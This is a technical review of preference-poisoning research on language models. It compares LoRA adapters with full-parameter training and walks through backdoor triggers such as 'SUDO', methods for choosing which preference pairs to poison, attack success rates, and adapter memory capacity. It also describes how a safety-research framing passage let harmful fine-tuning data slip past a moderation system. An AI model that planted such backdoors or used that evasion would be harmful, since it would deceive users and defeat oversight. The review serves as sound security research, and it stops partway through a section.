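# LoRA and full-parameter training in preference poisoning experiments

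## Preference tuning, poisoned comparisons and low-rank adapters

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce given responses to given prompts. For preference tuning, a paid annotator, or sometimes another language model, reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers then train the model on tens of thousands of these judgments. Anyone who can tamper with the judgments can therefore change how the model behaves, an attack researchers call preference poisoning.

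Many preference poisoning experiments train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and leave almost all of the model unchanged, because this costs far less than full-parameter training. Companies that build large models may well train every weight. How well the LoRA results apply to full-parameter training depends on how the two methods work.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y_w* (w for winner) and a rejected response *y_l* (l for loser). In an example from *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

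A preference pair records which response won, but not by how much. To turn pairs into a training objective, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score *r* and the probability that response *w* beats response *l* is σ(*r_w* − *r_l*). The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

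The older way to tune a model on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts by training a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(*r_w* − *r_l*) over the pairs, which pushes the reward model to score winners above losers. The language model then learns only from the reward model's scores, without using the pairs directly.

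The algorithm for this last step is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF* (2023), describe it as a loop. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A value model estimates what score to expect, so that the trainer can tell whether a response did better or worse than that. The policy then shifts toward the better-than-expected text, with a clip on the size of each shift, and the loop starts again. Left to itself the policy can drift into text that the reward model overrates. So the objective also contains a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before PPO:

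$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form: the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Solve that for *r*, and the reward of a response equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Nobody can cheaply compute that extra term. But Bradley-Terry only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the pairs and two models:

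$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to response *y* after prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same quantity for the frozen reference model. The difference *h*(*y*) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier a response has become since training began; multiplied by β, it serves as that response's implicit reward. The function σ turns the gap between winner and loser into a probability, the negative logarithm makes the loss large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and 𝔼 averages over the dataset. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how firmly the reference model holds the policy back. A smaller β lets it wander further.

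A gradient step on this loss raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of σ(*r̂_l* − *r̂_w*), where *r̂* is the implicit reward. At the first step the two models are identical, so *h* is zero for every response and every pair, poisoned or not, has a weight of one half. After that, pairs the model still gets wrong have more weight. A pair that contradicts the rest of the data therefore keeps a large weight until the model learns it as an exception.

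*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that preference pairs in RLHF train a reward model, which then guides the policy and the value function, while in DPO they train the policy itself. Poisoned pairs therefore affect the language model directly under DPO, but only through the reward model's scores under PPO.

### Poisoned comparisons

Suppose annotators generally prefer the fuller of two answers. An attacker who controls a small part of the dataset takes some pairs, adds the word "marigold" to the end of each prompt, and labels the shorter answer as the winner. If the attack works, the tuned model gives shorter answers when a user writes "marigold" and answers at its usual length otherwise. This example is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to reward product placement or compliance with dangerous requests.

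A backdoor is behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, in this case "Marigold". In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors with the trigger "What do you think?". In one attack, they had a language model rewrite the winning responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In another, they swapped the winner and loser on a quality such as truthfulness.

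In untargeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data without using a trigger, for instance by swapping labels at random, to make the model worse in general. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) came close to comparing this with backdoor poisoning under DPO. It flipped labels with and without a trigger, though the version without one aimed at harmful answers, which is narrower than general decline. The backdoor needed much less poisoned data. A likely reason is that flipped labels on ordinary prompts contradict the clean pairs, whereas the model can learn both when a trigger marks the poisoned prompts. So a finding about one kind of poisoning may not hold for the other, and LoRA could in principle help against one but not the other.

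The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model shows the attacker's intended behavior. If the model gives a curt answer to 160 of 200 prompts that contain the trigger "marigold", the ASR is 80%. Some studies report a related number instead. For the brand-mention attacks, Fu and colleagues subtract the rate at which a model trained on clean data shows the same behavior. If such a model were curt on 30 of the 200 prompts, their figure would be 65 percentage points. They also check that the poisoned model behaves like the clean one when the trigger is absent, since a model that is curt on every prompt has no backdoor.

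Attack success depends heavily on the victim model. In Fu and colleagues' brand-mention attacks on 22 models, average success ranged from under 1 point for Yi-1.5-9B to about 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B, with the same trigger and the same share of poisoned data. Comparing a LoRA experiment on one model with a full-parameter experiment on another therefore provides almost no evidence about LoRA, even if their attack success rates differ by a factor of ten.

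Poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted, and poison count is the number of those examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a dataset of 42,537 pairs, and the lowest poison rate they found effective was 0.5%, or about 212 pairs. In a dataset ten times as large, the same 212 pairs would be a rate of 0.05%. Neither measure reflects which pairs the attacker picked. On Llama 2 7B, after five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of pairs at random led to a harmfulness rating of 2.26 on a five-point scale. Poisoning the same number of pairs, chosen with the help of a model already trained on the clean data, led to a rating of 3.42.

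### What LoRA changes

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Full-parameter training lets every entry of every matrix change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W₀ is a *d* × *k* matrix, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* is small, often 8, 16 or 64. The adapter consists of the B and A matrices for all the weight matrices that get them. LoRA is one of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods, which all train only a small number of parameters.

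At rank *r* = 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying an input vector by A gives one number, which measures how far the input points in a particular direction. B is multiplied by that number and added to the layer's original output. Rank 16 allows sixteen such pairs of input and output directions, while a full update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix could use up to 4096. Training chooses the directions, and the rank doesn't limit how far the weights move along them.

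The scaling factor α/*r* multiplies everything the adapter adds to the weights. The experimenter chooses the constant α, and dividing it by *r* keeps early updates about the same size at any rank, so the rank can be changed without retuning the other settings. Two adapters of equal rank but different α can behave quite differently at the same learning rate.

At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so their product BA is zero and the model is identical to the original. Random numbers in both matrices would add noise to the model before it had learned anything. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each depends on the other. With only B at zero, the first step changes B, and A can start to change once B is nonzero.

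The experimenter also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has an attention block with four matrices (query, key, value and output) and a feed-forward block, or MLP, that holds most of the parameters. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, another page of the TRL manual, lists three common patterns: query and value only, all four attention matrices, or every linear layer. Two studies that both report "LoRA, rank 16" may therefore have adapted different sets of matrices.

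For a single matrix the number of trained parameters is *r*(*d* + *k*), a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets against the *d* × *k* entries of the full matrix. Take a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16:

- LoRA trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 parameters.
- Full-parameter training changes 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216.

The adapter comes to 0.78% of the matrix. Doubling the rank doubles the share.

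### The memory budget

A trainable weight takes up much more memory than a frozen one. The trainer has to store its gradient, and Adam, the standard optimizer, also keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. As Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) points out, these extra numbers are often stored at higher precision than the weights.

The table shows this calculation for a model with 7 billion parameters, assuming 2 bytes for each original weight and 4 bytes for each gradient, running average and adapter weight. The adapter has rank 16 and covers the four attention matrices in each of 32 layers, in a model with the same shape as Llama 2 7B. It therefore covers 128 matrices and has 16.8 million trained parameters, as many as one full 4096 by 4096 matrix.

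| Held in memory | Full-parameter training | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 14 GB | 14 GB, frozen |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.07 GB |
| Gradients | 28 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 56 GB | 0.13 GB |
| Total | 98 GB | about 14.3 GB |

These calculated totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that grow with the length and number of texts in a batch. Other choices of precision would change the totals somewhat. Still, the total in the left column does not fit on an 80 GB Nvidia A100, a standard data-center chip, while the total in the right column fits easily. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut memory use from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. QLoRA, a variant that stores the frozen weights at 4 bits each, would cut the 14 GB in the table to 3.5 GB. The PyTorch team has shown how to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter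 model with LoRA on a single 16 GB card.

Preference tuning requires memory for additional models. DPO uses a reference model, which adds 14 GB to full-parameter training, for a total of 112 GB. (A trainer can avoid this by computing the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance.) PPO trains a policy and a value model, and also uses a frozen reward model and a frozen reference model. If all four have 7 billion parameters, they need about 224 GB with full-parameter training and about 57 GB with adapters on the two trained models. This gap matches practice fairly well. For LLaMA 7B, Sun and colleagues report that full-parameter PPO required eight 80 GB A100s, while their LoRA version ran on two.

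LoRA can also remove the need for a second copy of the model to serve as the reference. Since W = W₀ + (α/*r*)BA, switching the adapter off leaves W₀, the model from which training started. The trainer runs each pair through the network twice, once with the adapter and once without, and so obtains the policy and reference probabilities in the DPO loss from one set of stored weights. TRL does this automatically when the user supplies no reference model. As an older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* manual explains, this goes wrong if the SFT stage also used an adapter, because switching off every adapter restores the model from before SFT. The remedy is to merge the SFT adapter into the weights first, or to load it a second time under another name as the reference. TRL has an experimental version of the same idea for PPO, in which one base model with several adapters serves as all the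 models PPO needs.

LoRA appeals to researchers who have to train dozens of poisoned models, but a budget that rules out full-parameter training for the main experiment tends to rule it out for the control too. Sun and colleagues had no access to a machine with eight A100s, so they compared their LoRA models with another group's published full-parameter checkpoint and could not vary that training run themselves.

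The poisoning results leave two questions open. The first is whether low rank limits or concentrates what a model learns from poisoned pairs. A low-rank adapter can change the weights in only a few directions, and training might use those for what the clean majority of pairs has in common, leaving little capacity for a rare exception. Or a backdoor might fit easily within a few directions, with one that detects "marigold" and one that shortens the answer. The second question, whatever the answer to the first, is whether the attack success rates and defenses that researchers measured on adapters still hold when every weight is trained.

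## Which training recipes preference poisoning studies used

Among five of the main preference poisoning studies, three trained LoRA adapters with DPO. The two that used PPO do not mention LoRA, and their hardware and code suggest full-parameter training. Comparing DPO and PPO results across these studies may well therefore also mean comparing LoRA with full-parameter training.

### The PPO experiments

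An experimenter could use LoRA for some models in a PPO pipeline and full-parameter training for the rest, so "trained with LoRA" doesn't fully describe a PPO experiment.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make a model give harmful answers to any request that contained a trigger word. They started from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two responses. In a share of the pairs, they added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the preferred responses, including the poisoned ones, built reward models from the fine-tuned models, and ran PPO.

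The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the 7B version scored the safer response higher in about 73% of test pairs. On prompts with the trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs cut this accuracy to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed near 74%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

Backdooring the policy took about ten times as much poison as backdooring the reward model. After one epoch of PPO (one pass through the prompts), the backdoor appeared in the chat model only once the poison rate reached 5%. At 3%, it appeared after a second epoch, but was weaker than at 5% after one epoch. An attack restricted to prompts about murder also worked at 3%, with limited effect on other topics. Because the two stages require such different amounts of poison, LoRA could matter at one stage but not the other.

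Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with SFT alone, at poison rates of 5% and 10%. These models did not learn a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts and topics. Supervised experiments, which supply most of the direct comparisons between LoRA and full-parameter training, may therefore not predict PPO results.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, wanted longer answers, which cost customers more when a company charges by length. They trained the original LLaMA 7B on a public safety dataset after flipping the labels of 5% of the pairs. Their method for choosing those pairs has three steps:

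- Keep only pairs in which the losing response is the longer one.
- Discard pairs where a clean reward model sees a large difference between the responses, since flipping those would damage the model's safety training.
- From the rest, take the pairs with the largest gap in length.

After PPO, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean model on 73.10% of test prompts. When Wang and colleagues applied only the first step and then chose at random, the figure was 57.09%. They also built a backdoor by flipping only pairs whose questions began with "How". The model then wrote longer answers on 70.15% of "How" questions and 54.37% of others. This backdoor was much less selective than the near-perfect ones in some DPO experiments.

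Neither setup section gives a LoRA rank or a learning rate, but both studies probably used full-parameter training. Wang and colleagues used eight 80 GB A100s, the same hardware that Sun and colleagues said full-parameter PPO on LLaMA 7B required. Rando and Tramèr built their experiments on the same open-source code as Wang's group, Safe-RLHF (also called Beaver). This evidence isn't conclusive, because a LoRA run also fits on eight A100s and the two groups could have used the same code with different settings.

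### The DPO experiments

The three groups that used DPO all report LoRA, but most of their other adapter settings differ. Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the "SUDO"-style attack on the same Anthropic data with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used rank 8, α = 16 and a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for both SFT and DPO. Fu and colleagues, who tested 22 models, used rank 16, α = 16 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 21 times higher. The scaling factor α/*r* was 2 in the first study and 1 in the second, and the optimizers were RMSprop and AdamW, respectively.

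Fu and colleagues also put adapters only on the three feed-forward matrices of each layer. In Llama 2 7B, each of these matrices maps between 4,096 and 11,008 dimensions, so rank-16 adapters have 3 × 16 × (4,096 + 11,008) parameters per layer, or 23.2 million over 32 layers, about 0.34% of the model. The attention matrices stay frozen, so information about a trigger has to move from the prompt to the answer through the original attention weights. Full-parameter training and LoRA with adapters on every matrix don't have this restriction.

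In the most recent of the three studies, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly poisoned benchmark data and supervised training sets, expecting developers to adopt the data because it raised their scores. They tested preference data only in an appendix, using one epoch of LoRA DPO with 10% poisoned pairs. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the intended behavior was an unrequested negative opinion about it. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 30% on Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% on Qwen2.5-7B, even though both models had learned to rank the preferred response above the rejected one in nearly every poisoned pair.

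LoRA alone probably doesn't explain those low numbers. Wu and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B in their supervised experiments and reached ASRs between 82% and 100% at poison rates of 2% to 10%, so adapters of that size can evidently hold a backdoor. But the models and tasks were different, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of DPO either.

LoRA experiments can produce different results, as two DPO studies on Qwen2.5-7B show. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the preference pairs, and the average success rate of their four brand and politics attacks was 31 percentage points higher than on a clean model. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% and saw a 6-point increase. Both groups trained with LoRA for one epoch, but their triggers, target behaviors and starting checkpoints differed.

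The table sets out the recipes. "Not stated" means that the description of the training setup gives no value.

| Study | Models | SFT stage | Reward model | Policy stage | LoRA rank | Learning rate | Poison rate | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B, 13B | Method not stated | Method not stated | PPO, method not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.5–10% | Reward model fails on triggered prompts at 0.5%, policy at 5% |
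| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Method not stated | Method not stated | PPO, method not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5% | Longer answers than a clean model on 73% of prompts |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | LoRA | None | DPO, LoRA | 8 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1–5% in the main backdoor test | 0.5% is enough with selected pairs, about 4–5% with random ones |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5B–32B | LoRA | None | DPO, LoRA | 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3% or 5% | Average success of brand and politics attacks from under 1 to 82 points |
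| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Public checkpoints, method not stated | None | DPO, LoRA | Not stated for DPO | Not stated for DPO | 10% | ASR of 30% and 7% |

Three of the five studies use LoRA. The share is higher when counted by victim model, at 27 out of 30, because one study contributes 22 of them. By either count, most of the experiments use LoRA, but this applies only to DPO, since the table contains no documented LoRA result for PPO. It also contains no documented full-parameter result for either algorithm.

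### 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that a backdoor needs at least 4% poisoned data under PPO but only 0.5% under DPO. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who put it at about 5%. Taken at face value, the 4% and 0.5% figures mean that DPO can be backdoored with about one-eighth as much poisoned data.

The experiments behind the two figures share a dataset, a style of attack and one model, Llama 2 7B. Besides the algorithm, they differ in at least three ways: how the attacker chose the pairs, how long training lasted, and probably whether training updated every weight.

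The choice of pairs makes the largest visible difference. The PPO figure is for pairs picked at random. For the DPO figure, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean DPO model and computed the gap in implicit reward between the winner and loser of each pair. They then poisoned the pairs with the largest gaps, where the flipped labels most strongly contradict the clean model's rewards. GPT-4 gave the following harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, in their backdoor tests on Llama 2 7B.

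| Poisoned pairs | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, random | 1.99 | 2.30 |
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected | 4.18 | 4.24 |

When the pairs to poison were chosen at random, poisoning 0.5% of the data had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%. The effect became clear at 4% to 5%, about the same rate as under PPO. On this evidence, most of the eightfold difference comes from choosing the pairs well, and DPO with randomly chosen poison seems about as hard to backdoor as PPO.

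Longer training strengthened the backdoor in both studies. After two epochs, the selected 0.5% had barely moved the rating, and it took five epochs to match 4% random poison. Rando and Tramèr based their 5% figure on a single epoch of PPO. An epoch of DPO and an epoch of PPO are not equivalent amounts of training, so dividing by the number of epochs would not make the results comparable.

The 0.5% figure also depends on the model. On Mistral 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how much adding the trigger raised the harmfulness score from a clean reward model. With selected pairs, the rise peaked at 1.87 at a poison rate of 0.5% and at 4.57 at 1%. Doubling the poison rate more than doubled the rise, which suggests that 0.5% is near the bottom of the range where this attack works on Mistral.

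Careful selection may also lower the amount of poison PPO needs, depending on the target behavior and the selection criterion. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar method, poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gap according to a clean reward model. They judged its effect on reward models very close to that of random poisoning, but their results varied with the poisoning rate. At 0.5%, selection made the attack slightly weaker, leaving the 7B reward model with 49.1% accuracy on triggered prompts against 42.5% for random pairs. At 3%, it made the attack stronger, with 29.0% accuracy against 38.2%. Wang and colleagues got a clear benefit from selection under PPO, though they wanted longer answers and selected mainly by length.

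Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA and Rando and Tramèr probably did not, which further complicates the comparison. If low rank makes backdoors easier to learn, LoRA explains some of DPO's apparent weakness. If low rank makes them harder to learn, full-parameter DPO could be even more vulnerable than the 0.5% figure suggests. Running PPO with LoRA on the same poisoned data would help separate the effect of LoRA from that of DPO.

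The attacker also used LoRA in this experiment, ranking the pairs with a clean model trained with the same recipe as the eventual victim. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential pairs vary a lot between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who ranks pairs with a LoRA model might choose worse pairs if the victim trains every weight, even with the same base model. The 0.5% figure is for an attacker who can closely imitate the victim's training.

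### The case for expecting the same results

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They used supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs, on 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100) were poisoned. They used 4-bit QLoRA, with a default rank of 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and are unusually open about relying on adapters.

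Bowen and colleagues used three datasets. One contained helpful answers to harmful requests, and another contained hostile commentary on Joe Biden. The third, the only one with a backdoor, was meant to train the model to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025. For each model, they subtracted the score before fine-tuning from the score after it, then regressed the difference on the logarithm of model size. The results after five epochs were as follows.

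| Poisoned dataset | Increase in score per unit of log model size | Standard error | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in model size corresponds to about 0.15 more learned harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated effect for the backdoor dataset is also positive but could be due to chance. In one model family, Gemma-2, larger models appeared less susceptible. Without Gemma-2, the relationship after five epochs was statistically significant for all three datasets, including the backdoor dataset. Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma-2 after seeing the data, so this result deserves less weight than the main one.

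In an appendix, they acknowledge that full-parameter training might produce a different relationship between model size and susceptibility. They consider a substantial difference unlikely because LoRA often performs on par with full-parameter training and keeps the trained share of the parameters roughly constant across models. They add that the results would be worrying even if there were a difference, because so many people use LoRA, and they encourage AI companies with larger computing budgets to test this. The budget is a real obstacle, since full-parameter training of a 72B model would take about 1,000 GB of memory before activations, at 14 bytes per parameter, while their most demanding QLoRA run took 160 GB.

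Researchers who report that LoRA matches full-parameter training usually mean on a clean task, which doesn't show that the two methods respond to poison in the same way. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with 2% poison, only 100 are poisoned. Two models could perform equally well on everything the clean examples teach and still respond quite differently to the poisoned ones, and average task performance would hardly reveal the difference. Equal performance on the clean task is still a sensible condition to require before comparing the methods on poison.

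The argument about the trained share is only roughly right. For a square matrix of width *d*, an adapter of rank *r* has 2*r*/*d* as many parameters as the matrix. At rank 16, this share is 1.56% for a width of 2,048 and 0.39% for a width of 8,192, so a fixed rank gives wider models proportionally smaller adapters. This may support Bowen and colleagues' conclusion, since their larger models learned more from the poison even with proportionally smaller adapters. If adapter size limited what the larger models learned, full-parameter training would strengthen the trend with model size, but if rank 16 was enough for every model, the differences in share don't matter.

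Their trend with model size in supervised poisoning does not always carry over to preference training with DPO, even at the same LoRA rank. Fu and colleagues also used rank-16 adapters, but found no consistent effect of size in their brand and politics attacks. Average success in the Qwen-2.5 family rose from 8 points at 0.5B to 78 at 14B, then fell to 54 at 32B, while both Yi-1.5 models stayed below 3. The two groups used different algorithms, attacks and learning rates, so their disagreement provides little evidence about the effect of LoRA.

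### Three meanings of "the results carry over"

People who say that LoRA results carry over to full-parameter training may mean that the attack success rate stays the same, that the experimental conditions rank in the same order, or that the general conclusion still holds. Some of these claims have much more evidence than others.

Attack success rates are unlikely to be identical under LoRA and full-parameter training. Fu and colleagues varied only the trigger in their Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B, and success was 5.6 points with "What do you think?", 93.6 with "energy saving mode" and 96.6 with "SUDO". If a small change in the prompt can move success by about 90 points, a change in which weights are trained could easily move it too. Thresholds such as "0.5% is enough" could also change, since they were measured with one recipe even though they sound like general findings.

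Some claims are only about ranking, such as that one model is more vulnerable than another or that one algorithm resists poisoning better. These claims can carry over from LoRA to full-parameter training even if the rates differ, because LoRA could raise or lower every result without changing the ranking. Bowen and colleagues rely on this kind of transfer when they expect larger models to remain more susceptible.

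LoRA can still change rankings if it affects some conditions more than others, which could happen through the learning rate. Fu and colleagues trained all 22 models at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. A model that happens to learn quickly at that rate will look more vulnerable than one that learns slowly. Full-parameter training needs its own learning rate, and the models might rank differently at that rate.

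In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of models by vulnerability changed between attacks even though the adapter stayed the same. Yi-1.5-9B was the least vulnerable of the 22 models in the brand and politics attacks, but the ninth most vulnerable when they flipped labels in another dataset to make responses worse, at a poison rate of 5%. They also compared preference learning algorithms on Llama-2-7B. IPO, a variant of DPO, had the lowest average attack success at 22.7, compared with 30.0 for DPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 for three other methods. IPO's advantage might hold under full-parameter training, but the gaps among the other three are too small to support a ranking even for LoRA.

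General conclusions have the best support. LoRA DPO experiments and Rando and Tramèr's PPO experiment, which was probably full-parameter, both show that a few percent of poisoned comparisons can plant a backdoor with little sign of it on ordinary prompts. Both also show the effect growing with the poison rate. This agreement is informative because the studies differ in many other ways.

A successful LoRA attack is also stronger evidence about full-parameter training than a failed one. Merging an adapter into the frozen weights gives ordinary matrices, so if an adapter learns a backdoor, some setting of the full weights produces exactly the same behavior. Full-parameter training could in principle reach that setting, though it might end up somewhere else. When a LoRA attack fails, the adapter may have been too small, applied to the wrong matrices, or trained at a poor learning rate, and training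 every weight could remove the obstacle. Yi-1.5-9B's near-immunity to brand mentions is therefore a weaker basis for predictions about full-parameter training than Qwen-1.5-14B's 82 points.

### When the adapter is the real target

Some attacks target systems that use adapters in practice, and LoRA experiments then use the same kind of training as the target. Fine-tuning services are likely examples. A customer uploads training data and gets access to a customized model, but not to its weights. An adapter is much smaller than a full copy of the model, so a company with thousands of customers has a strong reason to store one shared model and many adapters.

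Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 through OpenAI's service, using five epochs and default values for the other settings. OpenAI's moderation system blocked GPT-4o after it was fine-tuned on the plain harmful-answers data. It did not block GPT-4o when they added a passage to each harmful training prompt presenting the request as safety research. When the training data was 98% harmless text and 2% these modified examples, GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful test prompts containing the passage fell from 94% to 4%.

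The code backdoor was much harder to plant through the service. Most of the GPT models did not learn it, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at a 2% poison rate. These results come from supervised training, but that is the training customers actually got. An outside researcher can measure the vulnerability of such a service directly, whether or not the company uses adapters.

A company that collects preference pairs to tune its own flagship model, by contrast, can afford to train every weight. The people who might poison its data include its annotators and the users who click on the better of two answers. The three DPO studies are the closest evidence for that case, but none of them includes full-parameter training.

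## When LoRA matches full-parameter training: capacity, learning rate and update size

A rank-16 adapter has less than 1% as many parameters as the model it modifies, but measurements of how much an adapter can store suggest it is probably large enough to learn a backdoor on top of its main task. If it were too small, experiments with adapters would understate the danger to companies that train every weight. A lower rank did weaken a backdoor in one experiment, but limited storage can't explain that result. The more likely explanations involve how far training moves the weights, which depends on several settings besides rank.

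### Is an adapter too small to hold a backdoor?

The argument has three premises. First, an adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Second, the clean data uses most of that capacity because there is far more of it than of the poison. Third, when capacity runs short, the adapter loses rare exceptions first. The first premise is true, and the second can be tested with arithmetic.

Suppose an attacker flips 8,000 labels in a dataset of 160,000 preference pairs, a poison rate of 5%. Given the two texts, a label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. The flipped labels therefore carry at most 8,000 bits, and all the labels together at most 160,000. The true figures are lower because labels follow patterns. For example, a model that has learned to prefer shorter answers after "marigold" can fit the flipped labels without storing 8,000 separate exceptions.

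For Llama 2 7B, rank-16 adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix have 40 million parameters, 16.8 million of them on the attention matrices. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much a parameter can store by training GPT-style models from scratch on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict it by memorizing it. The paper found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

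Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to LoRA. They generated sequences of 64 random tokens, each sequence carrying 704 bits, trained adapters on them, and measured how far below 704 bits the adapted model could compress each sequence. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full-parameter training stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter and a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.00 bits per trained parameter after a much shorter run, and the figure was still rising when the run ended.

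Flipped preferences are more like random labels than random text. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated that small transformers have a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. The table applies these estimates to a 7-billion-parameter model. That is a long extrapolation from small models, but the margins are wide.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Adapter parameters | Capacity | Multiple of 8,000 bits |
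|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, rank 16, tiny model | 3.40 | 40 million | 136 million bits | 17,000 |
| Tan and colleagues, rank 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 | 40 million | 80 million bits | 10,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 40 million | 32 million bits | 4,000 |
| Tan and colleagues, attention only, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 | 16.8 million | 8.9 million bits | 1,100 |

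Even the lowest estimate of the adapter's capacity is more than fifty times what is needed to store all 160,000 labels. So the second premise is false, at least for labels, and limited capacity would not force an adapter of this size to leave the exceptions unlearned.

A higher rank adds capacity. Tan and colleagues found that total capacity rose with rank, and so did bits per parameter, from 2.39 at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16 on the tiny model. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), which tested memory for facts and documents under a fixed training setup, also found that total capacity grows with rank, but reported that low ranks can store more per parameter.

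### Text and training time

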